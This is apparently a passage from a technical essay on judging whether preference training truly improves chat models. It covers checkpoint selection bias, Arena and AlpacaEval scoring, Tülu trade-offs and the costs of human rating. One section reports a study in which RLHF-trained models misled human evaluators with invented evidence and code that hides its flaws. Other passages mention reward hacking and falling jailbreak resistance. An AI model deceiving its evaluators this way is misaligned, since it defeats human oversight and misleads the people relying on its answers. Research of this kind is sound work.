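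LMArena's best argument, made in *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that picking a variant that is truly better differs from picking one that was lucky, and that the first is part of a benchmark's job. For example, the two Aya-Vision candidates were 38 points apart, a little more than two standard errors, so part of the gap is probably real, and Cohere would have been right to prefer the higher-scoring version. Singh and colleagues address a different problem, the comparison between providers. In their simulation, a provider with a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one by testing several variants while its rival submits only one. The winning variant's rank is wrong to the extent that it won by luck. If the variant is truly better than the rival's model, its rank is fair, though it is weak evidence about the rest of the family.

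A model can have a real lead among voters because of features such as length or formatting. A provider that tests 27 variants may find the one whose style pleases voters most, just as selecting checkpoints by GPT-4's verdicts favors the one that suits GPT-4. LMArena's distinction between real differences and noise doesn't address this problem.

The site has one protection that fixed benchmarks lack, a steady supply of new votes. Suppose a variant won on 3,000 votes with a score that is 11 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, a score that pools all 5,000 is still $11\times3000/5000=6.6$ points too high, while a score based only on the new votes has no selection bias. LMArena, now called Arena, announced that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven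 AI Model Evaluation*, providers may still test multiple variants before a release. As of April 2026, Arena's policy is to mark pre-release scores as preliminary until there are enough new votes, and it no longer appears to use the ten-model threshold.

AlpacaEval doesn't collect new votes, so a checkpoint that won by luck keeps its score until someone generates new answers or uses new prompts.

### Remedies and their costs

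The simplest remedy is to fix the rule before looking at any scores, for example by always reporting the final checkpoint after three epochs. The reported score then has no selection bias, but the team may miss a better checkpoint and still needs some other way to choose the number of epochs. Tülu 2 came close to this approach. Its developers copied Zephyr's training settings and succeeded on their first run at 70 billion parameters, so only the final choice among the epochs left room for selection. Luck in Zephyr's MT-Bench grid may have influenced which settings they copied, but it could not inflate the scores of a different model.

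A team can choose a checkpoint using one set of prompts and report its score on another, so that luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the reported score. Splitting AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in half would raise the standard error on each half by a factor of 1.4, making both the choice and the reported score less precise. The bias also returns if the team looks at the score on the second set, dislikes it and picks another checkpoint.

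Zheng and colleagues chose between versions of a model using separate data, so they didn't have to split the benchmark. Their method, ExPO, takes the difference between a model's weights before and after preference training and moves the weights further in the same direction. They tried five step sizes, from 0.1 to 0.5 times that difference, and picked the one with the highest average score from a reward model on UltraFeedback's development prompts. None of the twelve models they tested had been trained with this reward model or on data it had labelled. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose for all twelve models, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. Since they didn't use AlpacaEval to choose the step size, picking the luckiest of five scores can't explain these gains. Choosing this way requires a development set that the team can't also use for reporting, and the checkpoint that the reward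 model scores highest may not be the one that people or GPT-4 would choose.

A favorable random seed can make a checkpoint truly better, and this advantage will show up on any prompts, so testing on separate prompts does not remove luck in training. Someone who only wants to use that checkpoint doesn't need to correct for this luck. But only runs with new seeds can show whether three epochs are generally better than one. Averaging over four runs halves the noise from both training and sampling.

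Four runs are practical for small models. Tunstall and colleagues typically needed two to four hours on 16 A100 chips for a run, so four runs would take 128 to 256 chip-hours. The single 70-billion-parameter run for Tülu 2 took several weeks, according to Interconnects, and most teams could not do four of those. A compromise that needs less compute is to choose the recipe from single runs, train the winning recipe once more with a new seed, and report only the new run.

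Another option is to take the earliest checkpoint whose score lies within one standard error of the best. If three epochs score 86.0%, 89.4% and 89.9% with a standard error of 1.2 points, the rule picks the second epoch. This trades a possible gain of half a point for a model that has stayed closer to the reference model and had less time to learn the judge's preferences. The rule would not have picked Zephyr's first epoch on AlpacaEval, because 86.07% is well below the threshold of $90.60-1.03=89.57\%$. When progress is slow but real, the rule can repeatedly discard small improvements. The chosen checkpoint's score can also be slightly inflated, because the choice depends on the same scores.

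Finally, a team can average the scores of neighboring checkpoints. Averaging three requires three times as many answers and verdicts, and it reduces the selection bias by a factor of $\sqrt3$ if the errors specific to each checkpoint are independent. These errors are rarely independent for neighboring checkpoints from one run, so the real reduction is smaller. The average also describes a stretch of training rather than the one model the team releases.

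Averaging the checkpoints' weights instead of their scores produces a single new model. The team then doesn't have to pick one checkpoint, as long as it decides in advance which ones to include. But when Zheng and colleagues mixed the weights of SFT models with those of their preference-trained versions, the mixture's reward usually fell between the two models' rewards. Averaging the first epoch with the third could therefore dilute a real gain. Averaging checkpoints that are close together is safer, and the resulting model needs its own evaluation.

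## How to recognize genuine improvement

New prompts and a new training run can reveal whether a gain was luck. A gain that survives both may still come from longer answers or from GPT-4's particular preferences. Genuine improvement has to persist under other kinds of measurement too. If a model's answers really are better after three epochs than after one, the following should hold:

- The gain appears on prompts that played no part in training or in the choice of checkpoint.
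- Judge models unrelated to the one that labelled the training data also report it.
- People who don't know which model wrote which answer prefer the later model's answers, given enough time to check them.
- Scores rise on tasks that need the same skill and have answers a program can check.

The last prediction applies only to the skill in question. A model that gives better travel advice won't necessarily get better at arithmetic, so a flat GSM8K score is no evidence that the advice didn't improve. But if a developer claims that a model follows instructions better, its IFEval score should rise if the claim is true. Scores on some tests hardly change with preference training. When Ivison and colleagues compared 14 preference datasets, the resulting models all scored within a point of each other on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. A flat MMLU score is therefore weak evidence either way.

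*Preference learning made easy* (2025) seems to conflict with this definition because it argues that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter on the basis of preference data alone. But that claim covers only what preference data can show. UltraFeedback alone can show at most how often a labeller with GPT-4's preferences would pick the model's answers. Finding out whether those preferences match what users need requires evidence from outside the dataset, which unrelated judges, human raters and checkable tasks all provide.

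Testing on new prompts can confirm the choice of a model even when its score falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training agents with reinforcement learning, reports peak scores of 66.7% and 41.7% on about 36 questions, with a margin of error of ±16 points. On a 500-sample evaluation, the scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%, but the version that had looked best still ranked first.

### Better chat at the cost of another ability

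A model can answer chat questions better than before and be worse at something else. The loss doesn't make the gain an illusion, but it can make the model a bad choice for some users. Tülu 2 is a good example, because Ivison and colleagues tested it on a range of benchmarks before and after its three epochs of DPO:

| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
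| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| Codex-Eval (programming) | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |

Most of the changes in the lower rows are too small to interpret. For instance, every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a subset of 200 questions and a standard error of more than 3 points. But the 70B model's loss of 17.8 points on TydiQA is far too large to be sampling error.

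Ivison and colleagues attribute the loss on TydiQA to the training data, which were mostly English at both the SFT and the DPO stage, and suggest that adding data in other languages might prevent it. Longer answers could also explain some of the loss. TydiQA gives the model a passage that contains the answer and scores the reply with F1, which combines the share of the reply's words that are in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that are in the reply. A correct two-word answer scores 1, but a twelve-word sentence containing the same two words scores 0.29. The 13B and 70B models, whose chat answers had lengthened the most, lost the most on TydiQA, while the 7B model lost only 1.9 points. Three models are too few to establish the cause, but some of the apparent loss of multilingual ability may come from the models starting to answer in full sentences. Reading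 a sample of the answers would show whether it does.

Averaging the benchmarks doesn't resolve the trade-off either. The 70B model's average over seven benchmarks (those in the table, but with a toxicity test in place of MT-Bench) fell from 73.8 to 72.1. Without TydiQA, it would have risen by about 1.0. The average counts a point of win rate the same as a point of word overlap in another language, which few users would do. Users have reason to prefer the DPO model if they write only in English and the SFT model if they need short answers in other languages.

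The epoch-by-epoch account in Interconnects covers only the gains on AlpacaEval, which were about 5 points, 4 points and almost nothing in the three epochs of the 70B run. The post expresses doubt about whether such small gains, from a GPT-4 judge with known biases, mean that the model is changing in the way its developers want. The paper reports scores on the other benchmarks only before and after the whole run, so the loss on TydiQA could have come early, with the large AlpacaEval gains, or late. If the loss had built up evenly, the third epoch would have lowered the TydiQA score by about six points and raised the AlpacaEval score by almost nothing.

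The 7B model gained 11.2 points on AlpacaEval, more than five standard errors, but its MT-Bench score didn't change. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, so a change of judge can't explain the difference. But MT-Bench includes follow-up questions and has no baseline answers, so the model may have improved only on single-turn questions, or only in ways that matter mainly in side-by-side comparisons. Noise could also hide an MT-Bench gain of about 0.2. The 13B and 70B models gained 0.30 and 0.40 on MT-Bench, so the evidence that chat answers improved is weakest for the 7B model, even though it lost the least on TydiQA.

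### When benchmarks peak at different times

Scores from before and after training can't show whether a model peaked partway through. In their 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO, Ivison and colleagues tracked a single run more closely, extending their best set-up from one epoch to three. That set-up used PPO to train the 13B Tülu 2 with a 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback.

| Benchmark | What happened over three epochs |
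|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Kept rising |
| IFEval | Best after about 500 steps, or half an epoch, then declined |
| GSM8K | Best at about one epoch, then declined |
| MMLU | Barely moved |

A team that looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have trained for three epochs or longer, while one that looked only at IFEval would have stopped halfway through the first. Ivison and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on benchmarks scored by a judge model, since a model's AlpacaEval score may improve while other desirable properties get worse.

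One run is enough to show that a judge's score can rise while checkable skills get worse. The decline on IFEval is stronger evidence against genuine improvement than the decline on GSM8K, because IFEval and AlpacaEval are both supposed to measure how well a model follows instructions. GSM8K measures a different skill, so its decline looks more like a tradeoff.

The run doesn't show how often this happens, or whether DPO, which reuses stored responses, behaves the same way. The timing of the peaks is also approximate, since each is the highest of several noisy scores from one training run. The experiment didn't include human ratings or a second judge, so people might still have preferred the later answers in conversation despite the weaker IFEval scores. In separate pilot runs, training for more than one epoch didn't improve results and occasionally made training collapse, and Ivison and colleagues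 used a single epoch for their main PPO results.

The closest recent counterpart for DPO is Najafi and Fyshe's *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025). They trained four models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters for five epochs on UltraFeedback combined with a smaller set of preference pairs. They used DPO, SimPO (a variant without a reference model), and their own method, MMPO, each with three values of $\beta$. Their plots show each run as a path, with the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 on one axis and average accuracy on ten language and reasoning tests on the other. An ideal run moves towards higher win rates without losing accuracy.

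They conclude that MMPO preserves the starting models' general abilities better than the two alternatives and reaches similar or higher win rates. If that is right, the losses that accompany a rising win rate depend partly on the training method and are not simply a consequence of better chat. Plotting both measures at every epoch is also clearly better than the before-and-after comparison for Tülu 2. But the ten tests are multiple-choice, so they can detect lost abilities but not whether the written answers got better, and the win rate still depends on a judge model.

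Other papers have the same gap. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and adds six tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, to look for an alignment tax. These tests are useful checks for damage, but good results on them don't make the win rates a more trustworthy measure of chat quality.

### Extra epochs that helped a narrow behaviour

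Repeated training can also improve a behaviour that is easy to verify. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) taught models to avoid a topic when instructed and discuss an alternative instead. For example, a model advising students on British universities might be told not to discuss American ones, even when a student asks about Stanford.

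They built a dataset of 162,000 conversations. In each preference pair, the rejected response mentioned the forbidden topic and the chosen one was a revision without it. They then ran DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model called OpenHermes, using Zephyr's training code but a much higher $\beta$ of 0.5.

| Epochs of DPO | Success on validation data | Gain over previous epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | – |
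| 1 | 80.2% | 14.6 |
| 2 | 81.2% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 82.8% | 1.6 |

These gains are more credible than most win rates. The topics in the validation data did not occur in training, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing which names to avoid. The judging was also easy, because GPT-4 only had to decide whether a response mentioned the topic. On 200 responses from the related test, GPT-4 agreed with two human annotators 98.5% and 94.5% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 95.5% of the time.

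The first epoch accounts for 85% of the total gain. Castricato and colleagues give no standard errors for the individual epochs. If the validation results were about as precise as the test results, the 2.6 points gained after the first epoch would be about two standard errors, so the later gain is probably real but small. They kept the one-epoch model because they wanted the new behaviour with as little other change as possible. They suspect that the high $\beta$ limited what further epochs could add.

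They also checked whether training made the models worse on other tests. After one epoch, the 7B model had gone from 5.19 to 5.28 on MT-Bench, and its average on four standard tests had gone from 57.4 to 58.1. A 13B model went from 6.28 to 6.09 on MT-Bench and from 61.4 to 61.8 on the standard tests. These differences are small enough to be noise. They don't report these scores for the second and third epochs, so we don't know whether the last 2.6 points of win rate came with losses on these tests.

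### Tülu 3's unseen evaluations

Checkable tests lose some of their value when developers use them to make decisions. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, dealt with this by dividing their benchmarks into two sets. The development set guided their choices of data, algorithms and settings. They didn't look at scores on the unseen set while building the models. Each skill except safety had benchmarks in both sets, which makes it possible to see whether a gain carries over. These are the results for the 8B model before and after DPO:

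| Skill | Development benchmark | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU: 65.9 → 68.7 | GPQA: 31.9 → 31.2 |
| Reasoning | BBH: 67.9 → 65.8 | AGIEval: 56.2 → 61.8 |
| Maths | MATH: 31.5 → 42.0 | DeepMind Mathematics: 32.3 → 33.0 |
| Programming | HumanEval: 86.2 → 83.9 | BigCodeBench: 11.5 → 9.5 |
| Precise instructions | IFEval: 72.8 → 81.1 | IFEval-OOD: 17.6 → 23.9 |
| Average | 64.9 → 68.3 | 29.9 → 31.9 |

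On average, the improvement carried over to unseen benchmarks. The 8B model gained 3.4 points on the development benchmarks and 2.0 on the unseen ones, while the 70B model gained 2.4 and 3.4. Results for individual skills were less consistent. The 8B model gained 10.5 points on MATH but only 0.7 on the unseen maths questions. Lambert and colleagues think most of this difference is due to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the models kept using it on the unseen test, where it wasn't required. This interfered with their reasoning and made the scoring program miss some answers, so the unseen score may understate their maths ability.

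IFEval-OOD contains 52 new kinds of instruction, such as using an emoji at the end of every sentence. Models score much lower on it than on IFEval, and Lambert and colleagues conclude that models generally overfit to IFEval. The gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting, since the new instructions may simply be harder. DPO raised the 8B model's score by 8.3 points on IFEval and by 6.3 on the new instructions, so most of that gain carried over.

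Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. Lambert and colleagues removed from the SFT data a collection of synthetic examples, some of which they had written to teach precise instruction-following. On IFEval, which tests familiar instructions, the model scored 53.6 without these examples and 72.8 with them. Its score on the new instructions in IFEval-OOD barely changed, from 18.0 without the examples to 17.6 with them. A program with fixed rules checked every answer in both tests, so a gain can fail to generalize even when no judge model is involved.

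Two chat benchmarks in the paper also ranked the same models differently. On AlpacaEval 2, the 8B Tülu 3 beat Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B by 34.5 to 24.2. On HREF, an unseen benchmark with 11 types of task and some human-written reference answers, it lost by 32.7 to 38.5. The order of the 70B models also reversed. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the rankings differ because the benchmarks contain different kinds of instructions. The judge may also have contributed, because HREF mostly uses Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is from the same family as the model that moved ahead. Its verdicts can't show for certain which models people would prefer, although the full HREF procedure agreed with human judgments 69.4% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (67%).

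The main omission from the unseen tests is safety. The 8B model's average on the safety tests fell from 93.1 to 87.2 with DPO, and its score for resisting one set of "jailbreak" prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its restrictions, fell from 88.3 to 69.7. Those tests were all in the development set, so we can't tell whether the loss would be larger or smaller on attacks the developers had not seen.

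### What human raters can confirm

Human ratings are the obvious way to check a judge model, but detecting a small difference takes many of them. Suppose raters compare answers from two checkpoints, and the later one gives the better answer on 54% of prompts. If two raters agree 67% of the time, as in the HREF study, and their errors are independent, each picks the better answer about 79% of the time. Raters then prefer the later checkpoint's answer in only about 52.3% of comparisons. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes roughly 3,600 comparisons, or 180 hours of work at three minutes each.

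Collecting only one human rating per comparison saves money but leaves no way to measure agreement between annotators. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) notes this limitation in its blinded audit of automatic win ratios, which used one human label per pair. Having two people rate even part of the sample would give an estimate of how reliable the ratings are.

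A larger problem is that training can make answers more convincing to people without making them more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known solutions. One 7B model answered questions about long passages by picking one of two options and arguing for it, and a different 7B model wrote programs. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after each model's PPO training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

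The question-answering model had two versions. One was trained with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and the other with a reward model that imitated careful human evaluations of this task. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
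|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After PPO with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The question-answering models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, so its faulty programs passed the evaluators' own tests more often.

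These results show that human approval can rise without genuine improvement, even when the reward comes from human votes, but not that it usually does. The passages were about 5,000 tokens long, too long for most people to read in three minutes, and the evaluators were wrong in more than 40% of cases even before PPO. Readers can see most of what matters in the response to an ordinary chat request, such as a polite email, so their approval reflects quality more closely. Human ratings are least reliable for long factual or technical answers, which take time, sources or specialist knowledge to evaluate. For these, a comparison on questions with checkable answers is more useful than additional quick votes.

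### Matching tests to explanations

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the win rate the most reliable measure. It counts a win rate above 55% against the SFT model, on at least 500 prompts, as a meaningful improvement, and treats a drop of more than 2% on a capability benchmark as a warning. If the reward model's score rises but the win rate stays flat, the guide attributes this to reward hacking.

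Combining win rates with capability tests is sensible, but the thresholds are too precise for the data. With 500 prompts, a 55% win rate has a margin of error of 4.4 points, so it only just excludes a tie. A 2% drop on a programming test with 164 problems is about three problems. A model would also pass these rules if its win rate had risen because the judge and the labeller were the same, as long as its other scores held steady.

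The next table shows what each explanation predicts for a repeat of the comparison between two epochs. The last column gives the prediction if the original gain was due only to luck and selection.

| Test | Better answers | Judge bias | Shared-judge effect | Luck with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, new prompts | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Unrelated judges, same saved answers | Gain remains | Gain remains if they share the bias | Gain shrinks | Much of the gain may remain |
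| Adjustment for length and formatting | Most of the gain remains | Gain shrinks if these features caused it | Gain may shrink | No systematic change |
| Human raters with enough time, new prompts | Gain remains | Gain shrinks unless people share the bias | Gain shrinks | Gain disappears |
| Checkable tasks for the same skill | Scores rise | No rise | No rise | No rise |

No single row distinguishes between all four explanations. For example, a different judge would still score the same lucky answers, and testing on new prompts would not remove any of the judge's biases.

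To see how the tests work together, suppose a team trains for three epochs and scores each checkpoint against the same baseline. The human raters see 1,000 of the new prompts, and the language test has 1,000 questions.

| Measurement | SFT | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 805 original prompts | 40.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4, 2,000 new prompts | 40.5 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
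| Unrelated judges, same new answers | 41.0 | 47.5 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| Unrelated judges, length-controlled | 41.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 48.0 |
| Human raters | 42.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| IFEval | 44.0 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 47.0 |
| Questions in other languages | 53.0 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 40.0 |

Subtracting the gains in the first four rows from one another splits each epoch's reported gain into parts:

| Part of the gain | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
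|---|---|---|---|
| Reported on the original prompts | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Gone on new prompts (luck) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Gone with unrelated judges (shared judge) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Gone after length adjustment (judge bias) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Remaining | 6.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Each part is an estimate. If scores on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.45, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 1.2 points on the 2,000 new prompts and 1.7 points for the human ratings. The length adjustment can also remove real gains in quality from the score, so the human ratings are a useful check on the last line.

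The first epoch passes every test, with a six-point gain left after the adjustments, the same gain in human ratings, and a five-point rise in IFEval. The second epoch is uncertain. The remaining 1.5-point gain and the 2-point gain in human ratings are both compatible with zero, while the four-point loss in other languages is more than two standard errors. In the third epoch, the win rate rises another three points with GPT-4 as the judge, but almost none of that gain appears with unrelated judges, and neither the human ratings nor IFEval rises. A small benefit is still possible given the human ratings, but the further six-point loss in other languages is much larger than noise would explain.

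A team with users in many languages should therefore release the first-epoch model, while a team that serves only English speakers could reasonably choose the second. Both teams would have released the third if they had seen only the GPT-4 scores on the original prompts.
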